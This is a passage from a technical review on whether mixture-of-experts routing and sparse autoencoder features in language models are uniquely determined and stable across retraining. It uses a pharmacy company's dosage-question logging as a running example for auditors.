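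This happens because, for a linear expert, changing its slope has the same effect on the density as changing its intercept and its router slope together. In the 2023 analysis, this interaction makes recovery very slow. If two fitted experts share one true linear expert, the error in the intercept shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. With three, the rate is n^(−1/12), and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much. Zhang and Zhang proved that the algebraic pattern behind these exponents continues for any number of copies, but deriving rates from it still requires a repaired argument.

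Other kinds of expert can be estimated from less data because they are strongly identifiable, meaning that no small change in one of an expert's parameters can be imitated, up to second order, by changes in its other parameters or in the router. Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) report in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* that small neural networks with sigmoid, tanh or GELU activations meet this condition, while linear and polynomial experts don't. According to Bariletto and colleagues, estimating a strongly identifiable expert to within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^−2 observations if one fitted expert matches it, and ε^−4 if several do. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much data in the first case and 16 times in the second.

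These results warrant some caution because they rely on the same type of inequality as the 2023 proof. Bariletto and colleagues assume that exact duplicates don't occur, but near-duplicates still can, and these appear to cause the same problem when there are at least two fitted experts for every true one. The construction copies the experts exactly and changes only the router, so it doesn't refute the rates for the experts.

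The 2024 paper contains the clearest case of a model that predicts well even though its experts are poorly estimated. The observer sees a noisy version of the weighted sum Σ πⱼ(x)·hⱼ(x), and no single expert produces the outcome. With n observations, the error in the estimated sum shrinks like √(log n / n). But when the fitted model may have too many experts, the error in linear experts shrinks more slowly than any power of n, possibly as slowly as 1/log n. At that rate, an analyst with 1,000 observations would need a million to halve the error.

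Nguyen, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* that, under sparse routing, a Top-K model with too many experts may need to activate more of them than the true model does. Otherwise the router may leave out some of the fitted experts that together approximate a true one.

### What training finds

All these recovery results also assume that the analyst can find the best-fitting parameters or, in the Bayesian case, the full posterior. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to reach the best fit. The bounds based on separation also assume that all experts share a known noise variance.

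Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, analysed a simplified form of gradient training. Their data come from several clusters, each with its own function, plus a shared function whose effect differs between clusters. They trained the experts first, then the router, then the experts again. In this setting, they proved that a mixture of experts learns to send inputs from different clusters to different experts, while a comparable ordinary network can miss the shared function entirely.

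The clusters are a property of the data, and training recovers them, but the random starting weights determine which experts serve which cluster. Before training, each expert is slightly better aligned with one cluster's function than with the others, and training amplifies this lead. The number of experts per cluster varies for the same reason. One experiment used 8 experts and 2 clusters. If each expert is equally likely to start closer to either cluster, only 27% of seeds will produce an even split.

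An auditor could expect such a model to group inputs the same way after retraining, but could not expect that exactly one expert would still serve a given cluster.

### When there are no true experts

Bariletto and colleagues note that a "true" number of experts need not exist unless the data come from a mixture of experts. Human language does not come from a process that routes tokens to 32 experts, so a language model's fitted experts have no true experts to approach, and the recovery rates have no direct meaning there.

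The guarantee for Top-1 routing is of little use here in any case. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that many large models activate two or more experts per input. With four active experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, the separation exponent would be 6, and with eight, as in OLMoE, it would be 14. These models also add their experts' outputs together, which is closer to the weighted sum in the 2024 paper than to a mixture in which one expert produces each outcome.

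The main reason for doubt carries over better than the guarantees do, because it doesn't depend on there being a true model. If two experts compute nearly the same thing on the tokens either could process, the router can divide those tokens between them in many ways with almost no effect on the loss, so minimizing the loss does little to determine which division training produces.

This matters when an auditor's claim extends beyond one set of weights to the next model. The auditor can start testing such a claim by comparing the experts' outputs on the same tokens. If expert 17's output on dosage questions is close to that of several other experts, its role is probably replaceable, and the auditor should not expect to find it again after retraining. A clearly different output is some evidence of a distinct role, but only a second training run can show whether that role reappears.

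## What routing in trained language models supports

The pharmacy company's claim about expert 17 can be wrong in three ways. The router may send dosage questions to expert 17 even though the model would answer just as well without it. The expert may matter, but for so many subjects that "dosage" is a poor description of what it does. Or the claim may not hold for another model trained from a different seed. Evidence about one of these problems does not settle the others, and most studies of trained language models examine only what experts do in a single finished model.

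### Does it matter which experts the router picks?

The most direct test replaces the router's choices with random ones and leaves the experts unchanged. If randomly chosen experts did as well as the router's picks, the experts would be interchangeable on that text. Some models have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. These stay active under random routing, so the output should change less in such models, and a small change is only weak evidence that the routed experts are interchangeable.

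Removing experts is a related test, and its result can depend on whether the model is reading or writing. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) pruned the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, keeping only the 12 of 32 experts that the router used most on a single handwritten paragraph. With the last two layers pruned this way, the loss on prompts alone rose by less than 10% on each of four topics, but it rose substantially once the text included an answer. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read a very hard exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Its expert use diverged between the two only as it wrote its answer.

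Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers are preparing the stock phrases that open every gpt-oss reply. The effect shrank when they removed the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message), and they saw nothing comparable in an ERNIE model that does not write out its reasoning. If expert 17 is in one of these layers, a log that covers only the prompt might record every question or none.

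Removing experts throughout a model does more damage. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts removed by REAP, a published method that tries to remove the experts that matter least. It averaged 60.8 on 11 tasks, compared with 78.5 for the full model. Removing half the experts at random would probably lower the score further.

The choice of test text can also determine which parts look dispensable. Zhou and colleagues' own pruning method ranks individual neurons on sample texts and removes the lowest-ranked. After they removed half the neurons from the experts of the same Qwen model, it scored 0.6 on the programming test HumanEval when the sample texts covered eleven domains, and 63.4 when they covered only five domains that involve writing out an answer. A company that tests expert 17 on the wrong questions could misjudge its importance just as badly.

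*The Expert Strikes Back* tests whether an expert pushes the model towards particular words. A language model wrote 20 short texts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only a label that described the expert's job. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should activate on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On texts written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

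That last figure is less impressive than it looks because OLMoE selects only 8 of 64 experts. If it used them evenly, any given expert would be absent 87.5% of the time. Any active expert that favours the target word also necessarily ranks in the top eight. The test mainly shows that the labels predict when the router will select an expert. It doesn't show what the model would do without that expert, because others might make up for the loss.

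### Routing and the geometry of activations

Wang and colleagues trace routing back to the activations that reach the router. Since the scores are a matrix P times a token's activation vector h, two tokens with similar vectors get similar scores:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖·‖h₁ − h₂‖.

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. If it is 2 and the two activation vectors are 0.1 apart, the score vectors are at most 0.2 apart. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound that focuses on the directions in which the data vary most.

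Similar router scores can still lead to different experts, because a small change can reverse the order of two close scores. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the activations, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. If expert 17 is usually the last one the router picks for a dosage token, a small change of wording could drop it.

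Geometry and domain expertise are compatible explanations, although the paper's title contrasts them. Wang and colleagues compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 of mathematics in five models. Sequences from different datasets had less similar activations, which would explain why earlier studies saw different domains use different experts. A model that keeps medical text in a separate region of activation space could route that text to separate experts. But the geometry gives no reason to expect that region to match a human category such as "dosage".

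It also limits what can be distinguished from a log, since tokens with quite different activations can go to the same experts. Routing also depends on context: gpt-oss-20b sent the same six-token sentence to different experts depending on whether the surrounding text was medical or everyday, and the difference grew in the later layers. The company therefore has to test dosage questions inside realistic conversations.

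### A Java expert

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute instead of how often the router selects them. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts per token. Such an output is a weighted sum of expert outputs uⱼ, with router weights gⱼ. The SAE computes the activation of feature i from that sum with a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, so the activation of any active feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

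fᵢ = Σ gⱼ·(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ.

Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's share of the total contribution to a feature on each token, counting negative contributions as zero (contributions of 6, 3 and 1 give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%). They then averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and said that an expert dominates a feature if its final share is at least 20%. An even split among 128 experts would give each less than 1%.

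In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominating expert. GPT-5.5 then wrote descriptions of up to 2,000 dominated features per expert and judged whether each description fitted a theme.

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of its features | Share in the other 127 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
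| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are strong results for the four experts, but Zhuo and colleagues chose them as illustrations after reading the descriptions. Expert 72 in the same layer combines algorithms with exercise and muscle health. The study covers only one model, and any instability in SAEs between training runs also affects its results.

A log's usefulness depends on how much of the Java work goes through expert 50, which the 86.7% doesn't measure. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. Experts in this layer dominate 9,170 features on average, so if expert 50 is typical, it dominates about 7,950 Java features. At 1.9%, the other 127 experts would together dominate about 22,100, counting a feature twice when two experts dominate it. Expert 50 would then account for only about a quarter of the total. The true share could be higher, because even a few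 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 would inflate the 1.9%, and shares of features need not match shares of tokens. Still, most of the Java work could easily go through other experts, even when one expert is nearly pure Java.

### Do finer topics settle the disagreement?

Lasy and colleagues found less specialised experts, with each expert's most predictive features spread over about 11 topics. Part of the difference may come from what each study measured, because a router can select an expert that then contributes little. In layer 30 of the Qwen model, the largest router weight averaged 23% of the total, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% on average. The models also differ. Lasy and colleagues studied layers with 32 and 64 experts, where each expert has to cover more topics than in a layer with 128.

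The neuron-level study by Zhou and colleagues falls somewhere in between. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, and random selections would share about 6%. Of the neurons selected for only one domain, 66% to 83% were in experts where that domain was over-represented. These experts received a larger share of the tokens from their own domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But neurons selected for only one domain made up only 28% to 40% of each domain's selection, so experts are partly specialized by domain, but much of their computation is not domain-specific.

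Using finer topics resolves part of the dispute. Zhuo and colleagues group 28 of the 128 experts in layer 30 under computing, so none is "the computing expert", but the label "Java" fits expert 50 well. Someone who only counts how often each expert is selected on a broad collection of code could miss this. Another 36 experts deal with features such as punctuation, language and identifiers, which a list of subjects would omit.

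Finer topic labels only produce a longer list for experts such as expert 72 and the one in Lasy and colleagues' study that responds to both medical conditions and electronic components. Applying both methods to the same layer would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models and how much from the measurements.

*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts in late layers generally have narrow jobs. It divides the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measures how far the words that an expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. The departure was largest with 5,000 clusters. However, merging clusters cannot raise this measure, so fine clusters would score at least as high even if every expert specialised in a broad topic. The paper's labels for each expert's job are better evidence, because in most cases a language model could use them to tell texts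 on which the expert was active from texts on which other experts were, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.8. But the labels come from the 20 texts on which each expert had its strongest effect, so they may not describe what it usually does.

Which neurons are important also depends on the format of the task, not only its subject. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with tasks that require a written answer, within the same kind of content. The important neurons for the two formats overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A company that identifies its dosage expert using medical exam questions would have to repeat the search using real conversations.

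### What the 60% overlap means

Wang and colleagues report that different models answering the same question share only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than for entirely different questions. If this comparison matched experts by number across separately trained models, the result is meaningless as evidence about retraining, because the numbering is arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from a mathematics competition, and apparently ran all of them through each of three MoE models. If so, the "different models" are the ones that wrote the solutions, and each comparison uses only one MoE for routing. Expert numbers then refer to the same experts throughout a comparison, so no matching is needed, and the paper describes none. On this reading the comparison is valid, but it provides no evidence about whether a second training run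 would produce the same experts.

The 60% overlap is hard to interpret because the paper gives no chance level. For each solution, Wang and colleagues took the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of the routing. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one, so two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common would score 15/25, or 60%. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If the router used all experts equally, each set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. If each set contained half the experts, the chance overlap would be about 33%. The 60% could therefore reflect a good deal of shared routing or none beyond chance.

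Two solutions to the same question by different authors overlapped about as much as two solutions to different questions by the same author. Two attempts by the same author at the same question overlapped far more. The author therefore seems to matter about as much as the question. If the pharmacy company tests its log on questions written by its own staff or by a chatbot, the results may not hold for its customers' questions.

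### A router with a known good answer

Studies of released models have no correct division of labour among experts to compare with. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, created one by training small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token. A reference router gave each language its own four experts. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, so the reference router assigned only the half of the tokens whose language a classifier could identify most confidently, and the model learned to route the rest.

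The reference router achieved a lower loss than any of the learned routers tested. Routing every token by its language gave the worst result. The reference router is therefore a good standard for this dataset, although another division could be equally good.

Falke and colleagues scored learned routers by purity. For each expert, they found the most common language among its language-specific tokens and calculated that language's share, then averaged the shares over the experts. An expert that receives 90 Thai tokens and 10 Hindi ones scores 0.9, and one that receives all eight languages equally scores 0.125. Renumbering the experts doesn't change the score, so researchers could compare it between separately trained models. However, a model with two Thai experts and six German ones could have the same purity as a model with four of each.

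The main influence on purity was the scope over which training balanced the load. Developers usually push a router to use all its experts about equally, since otherwise it tends to send most tokens to a few. If training checks this balance within one sequence, and that sequence is in Thai, the router has to spread Thai over all 32 experts. If training checks it over 64 sequences in several languages, the router can reserve a few experts for Thai and still use all of them equally. Across 98 configurations, a wider scope allowed more specialisation for the same balance, while the choice of balancing method made little difference.

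Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common. In a batch made up entirely of medical text, training would therefore push the router to ignore the fact that the text is medical, which is the property a medical expert needs. Their proof uses a simplified balancing penalty and small router scores, so they expect only a partial effect in real training.

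Whether a dosage expert can form may thus depend on a training setting that the pharmacy company has never seen. Nor can the company necessarily tell from the model's loss whether one has formed. On the eight-language data, the rank correlation between the loss and a combined score for specialisation and balance was −0.80. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mix of training text, the loss on that mix correlated at only −0.28 with the scores from the language test. With larger models, a wider scope did lower the loss on Dolma3.

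### Would expert 17 come back?

None of these language-model studies compares two pre-training runs that differ only in their seed. Most analyse released models. Zhou and colleagues also follow checkpoints within single runs, and Falke and colleagues report no repeats of the same configuration. Tran and colleagues matched separately trained models, but those models shared a pretrained backbone. These studies therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a dosage expert would reappear after full retraining.

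The closest comparison across seeds comes from computer vision. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to imitate three existing models, called teachers. Four of its layers each had 15 routed experts, of which the router picked three. The team repeated the training with different seeds, matched each run's experts to those of the first run with the Hungarian algorithm, and plotted how often each expert was used for each teacher. The same broad pattern appeared every time, with different groups of experts used for different teachers.

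This is encouraging, but the router received the teacher's identity as an input, whereas a language model's router receives no label saying that a question is about dosage. Tang and colleagues also judged the agreement by eye and gave no score for it. Matching can make even unrelated runs look alike. If each expert served one teacher at random, with five experts per teacher in one run and seven, five and three in another, matching could still line up 13 of the 15 experts.

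Tang and colleagues also describe their plots inconsistently. In the comparison of seeds, they describe the early layers as sharply divided between teachers and the deepest layer as mixed. In a later appendix, they describe the earliest of these layers as diffuse and the deep ones as sharply divided. The experiment is fair evidence that separate groups of experts recur across seeds, as Kawata and colleagues' theory would predict, but poor evidence that any individual expert does.

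Within a single run, routing seems to settle early. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found this during pre-training of OpenMoE, a family of open models, and purity in Falke and colleagues' models levelled off after 25% to 30% of training. Early settling helps an auditor who follows one model through the rest of its training, but it does not imply that another run would settle the same way. It may even make a different outcome more likely, if small initial differences get locked in before the experts have learned much.

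An expert's traffic can also stay nearly the same while its internals change. Zhou and colleagues identified 240 transitions between OLMoE checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing load moved, but the correlation between the old and new neuron rankings was below 0.90. On fresh text, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again. If expert 17 still receives dosage tokens at a later checkpoint, the log may still work, but an earlier test of how the expert processes those tokens may be out of date.

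Zhou and colleagues found high correlations between expert rankings for post-training as a whole, but the rankings changed more when developers first trained a base model on example answers. The median correlation for that step was 0.989 for OLMoE but 0.915 for Instella, another open model. Later steps changed the rankings very little. The company should therefore repeat its tests if it fine-tunes a base model, even though it is not training a new one from scratch.

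Changing how a model is trained can change how its router works. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have the same architecture, but their developers used different optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) and different balancing methods. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's router gives less weight to the direction that its tokens share, while Moonlight's does not. A new model with the same number of experts may therefore differ from an earlier one in more than how its experts are numbered.

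### Logging by expert

If the company stores every question that sends any token to expert 17, it will store nearly every question. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert receives 12.5% of tokens on average. If tokens were routed independently, 93% of unrelated 20-token questions would reach the expert at least once.

A threshold works better. Suppose expert 17 receives 40% of dosage tokens, and the log stores a question only if at least five of its tokens reach the expert. Under the same assumption, the log would store 95% of 20-token dosage questions and about 10% of unrelated ones. It would store only 1% of five-token dosage questions, since all five tokens would have to reach expert 17. Requiring at least a quarter of the tokens instead would raise this only to 66%. Real tokens share a context and are not independent, so the company would have to measure these rates on actual conversations.

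For each new model, the company could repeat the search on one set of dosage questions, choose the experts and threshold that work best, and report what share of a second set it can detect from the log using those choices. An auditor can compare that share between models even if the models' experts have nothing in common. If no choice of experts gives an acceptable share, the company will have to select conversations by their text instead.

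## Conditions under which learned features are unique

The pharmacy company could log by feature instead of by expert, storing every conversation that activates a "dosage" feature. A model's file contains its experts but no list of features, so an analyst has to fit a second model, usually an SAE, to the activations. The feature is therefore only as well determined as that fit.

### A round cloud has no axes

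Suppose two independent properties of a text, z₁ and z₂, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation is x = z₁a + z₂b for two directions a and b. A plot of z₁ against z₂ shows a round cloud, because the joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent normal variables with variance 1, and

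x = u₁·(a + b)/√2 + u₂·(a − b)/√2.

Both descriptions give exactly the same activations, and so does a rotation by any other angle. If z₁ measured dosage and z₂ measured the patient's age, an analyst with unlimited data could not tell whether the features were dosage and age or two blends of them.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for networks that learn the hidden variables behind data. If the hidden variables are rotated, the network can undo the rotation in its first step, so the distribution of the data stays the same.

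The same problem arises for distributions other than round clouds. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a density can be transformed into infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution, but in which every new variable depends on every old one. For points spread evenly over a unit square, one such transformation converts each coordinate to a normal scale, rotates the point, and converts back. A 45-degree rotation moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82). The points still fill the square evenly, but changing either old coordinate changes both new ones.

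The theorem shows that no method can find the true variables without assumptions about the model and the data. A method can still succeed when its assumptions fit the data, but success may be hard to recognise. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

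### What restores the axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent sources from their mixtures, up to order and scale, if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed. For example, two independent, uniformly distributed sources fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where the vertical coordinate must be zero at the left and right corners. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and only the original axes give independent ones. Nonlinear mixing removes this guarantee, because some nonlinear transformations mix the sources but keep the square evenly filled, so the resulting variables are also independent.

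Khemakhem and colleagues restore uniqueness with an extra observed variable, such as a class label or the time. They assume that the hidden variables are independent once this variable is known. Suppose the company knows whether each question came from a patient or a pharmacist. Among patients, z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1, but among pharmacists z₁ has variance 4. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 among pharmacists, so they are not independent and the analyst can reject them. Under further conditions, this approach identifies the hidden variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. Roughly speaking, if the label changes only the variables' averages, an unknown linear mixture remains.

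This theorem allows at most as many hidden variables as the data have dimensions. Researchers use SAEs because they suspect that language models represent more features than the models have dimensions, which they call superposition. SAEs rely instead on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

### One vector, two codes

An SAE approximates an activation x by Dz, where the columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions, or atoms, and the code z gives the strength of each. Given D, the code is unique if x has only one code with at most k nonzero entries. The dictionary is unique if only one D gives every activation such a code. The company needs both to be unique, because its log depends on when the dosage feature is active as well as on its direction.

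In a plane with three atoms, e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the vector (1, 1) can be written as e₁ + e₂ or as √2·d. If a code may use only one atom, √2·d is the only option. Any vector with a one-atom code has only one such code, because no two atoms lie on the same line. Choosing the code with the fewest atoms gives a unique answer for (1, 1) but not for (2, 1), which equals both 2e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + √2·d. Many SAEs also penalise the sum of the coefficients, which is 3 for the first code and about 2.41 for the second. This penalty selects the second code, but the selection comes from the analyst's choice of penalty, not from the data.

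The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by some set of nonzero weights. Codes that use at most k atoms are unique if the spark exceeds 2k, because subtracting two different codes for the same vector would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. The spark in this example is 3, so the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

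Computing the spark is impractical for large dictionaries, so analysts often use the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Codes with at most k parts are unique if (2k − 1)μ < 1. In the three-atom dictionary, μ is 0.71, so this condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the looser condition (k − 1)μ < 1, but this does not guarantee uniqueness, because the three-atom dictionary satisfies it for k = 2 even though (1, 1) has two codes.

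Typical SAEs can't meet the coherence condition that guarantees unique codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations. The guarantee would require μ below 1/79, or about 0.013. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review lower bounds on how much directions must overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ at 0.033 or more, so even the best possible arrangement would guarantee uniqueness only for codes with up to 15 active atoms. Codes with more active atoms could still be unique, but coherence can't establish it.

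Nelson and colleagues also prove that two encoders can use the same fixed dictionary and reconstruct inputs equally accurately, yet activate different features. Their construction resembles the three-atom example, with two extra atoms placed in the plane of two others. All its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so it is an extreme case and does not show that ordinary SAE dictionaries behave this way.

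### When the data determine the dictionary

With one-part codes, the activations lie on lines through the origin, one line for each atom. Another dictionary of the same size must also have one atom on each line, so it can differ only in the atoms' order and scale. With two-part codes, the activations fill planes, and an atom's direction is the line where two planes meet. For example, a "dosage and child" plane and a "dosage and liquid medicine" plane could meet along the "dosage" direction.

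If dosage only ever appears with "child", there is no second plane whose intersection with the first would identify the dosage line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes more generally that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sufficiently varied sparse data determine the dictionary. If the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k and the data contain k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k atoms, any dictionary of the same size that represents the data as sparsely has the same atoms, up to order and scale. For 16 atoms and three-part codes, this takes 4 × 560 = 2,240 examples. For 4,096 atoms and 40-part codes,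 it would take about 10⁹⁸ examples. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens.

These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that some or all atoms can be recovered from noisy data with far fewer combinations, and even when the analyst overestimates the dictionary's size or the spark condition fails.

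### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of its code and sets the rest to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies Hillar and Sommer's theorem to these SAEs. Two TopK SAEs must have the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly and each encoder recovers every k-sparse code z from Dz, where D is that SAE's dictionary. The last condition ensures that different sparse codes produce different vectors, since an encoder returns only one code for each vector. However, training only rewards accurate reconstruction of the data, so it may not produce an encoder that recovers every sparse code.

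Song and colleagues tested the idea with 16 random feature directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. After matching, the atoms of TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAEs did little better than chance.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best SAE is unique and recovers the true features if those features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions form an acute angle. Extreme sparsity means that an activation almost never contains more than one feature, whereas the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues use 40 features per activation. The angle condition is also restrictive, because a 768-dimensional space can contain at most 1,536 directions with no acute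 angle between any two.

In an example from Cui and colleagues, three features are active at once with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The activation contains only the difference between those two, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. No tool could recover 1.0 and 0.8 from the difference alone.

In practice, nobody knows how many features a model has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its conditions, there is a smallest set of features, and every other valid dictionary contains nearly the same features or splits them into parts. The theorem therefore allows a "dosage" feature to be split into "children's doses" and "adults' doses".

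One of their conditions limits how often features occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's appearances that also include any given other feature must be well below 1/√n. For 4,096 features, this limit is 1.6%. If 40 features are active on each token, the average share is 39/4,095, or just under 1%, and related concepts such as drug names and doses would exceed the limit many times over. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

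Nelson and colleagues proved the result closest to practical conditions, because it allows for reconstruction error and only concerns combinations of features that actually occur. They take the atoms active on any two activations and require that every code z built from those atoms satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

A small δ means these atoms are nearly perpendicular. If the data are also varied enough, two SAEs' dictionaries and codes approach each other, up to order and sign, as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While checking the proof in the proof language Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about how varied the data are was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

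### Which assumptions hold in a language model

The codes of a TopK SAE are exactly sparse by design, but the activations may not be that sparse. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAE left about 17% of the activations' squared length unexplained. Song and colleagues' theorem requires zero error, while Nelson and colleagues' theorem allows some, but they do not calculate how far apart two dictionaries could be with 17% error.

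They did measure how close active atoms come to being perpendicular, using the average squared deviation from a perfectly perpendicular set. The ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.18. Adding a penalty during training lowered the score to 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected of random directions. This is encouraging, but the theorem depends on the worst combination of atoms, and a low average doesn't rule out a few bad combinations.

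The assumption about varied data is largely unchecked. The theorem requires that wherever a set of 40 atoms is active, their strengths vary in 40 independent ways. Nelson and colleagues argue that only pathological data would violate this, but they did not measure the variation. It seems quite possible that activations around some topic vary in only 20 independent ways, in which case other 40-atom codes could fit them equally well.

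The theorems also apply only if the encoder finds the right code. An ordinary SAE encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and drops the small entries. According to Shi and colleagues, recovering every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features, while a sparse optimisation algorithm needs a width roughly proportional to that number. For 40 active features, the widths are 1,600 and 40, ignoring constants and logarithms.

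Nelson and colleagues tested an encoder that refines its code in five steps. On synthetic data, it almost eliminated the disagreement between training runs. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed activations better but made the codes less consistent, so a weak encoder can't fully explain the disagreement there. They suspect that training fails to reach the best solution.

Chen and colleagues prove that a training procedure finds the true features, which is unusual, but the proof covers a simplified procedure and random feature directions. Good scores on real models don't show that training has succeeded. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

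### Concepts that occur together

Even a perfectly trained SAE may not contain the features an auditor expects. Suppose e₁ stands for "medical question" and e₂ for "asks for a dose", which occurs only in medical questions. Dosage questions have the activation (1, 1), and other medical questions have (1, 0). A dictionary with atoms e₁ and e₂ reconstructs both perfectly, and its feature strengths for a dosage question add up to 2. A dictionary with atoms e₁ and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 is just as accurate, but its feature strengths for a dosage question add up to only 1.41.

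An SAE that penalises this sum will therefore favour the second dictionary, in which e₁ is active only on medical questions that don't ask for a dose. Every example that activates e₁ would look medical, so an analyst would reasonably label e₁ "medical question". But a company that used e₁ to choose which conversations to log would miss every dosage question.

Researchers call this absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives it from conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under such a penalty. Under these conditions, no feature can be active only when another one is, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses. It has to divide dogs into separate groups, such as labradors and other dogs.

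Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the SAE's training data. An SAE can pass this test without being the best solution or the only one. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a rare feature for French loan words was active across much of the French text, including whenever a feature for "as" or "like" was active. A company that fits its SAE to English conversations should therefore check the dosage feature again before using it on Spanish ones.

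A larger dictionary does not settle the matter, because features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, an optimal dictionary assigns a separate atom to every direction in which the data lie from a central point. The analyst's choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines whether there is one dosage feature or fifty.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

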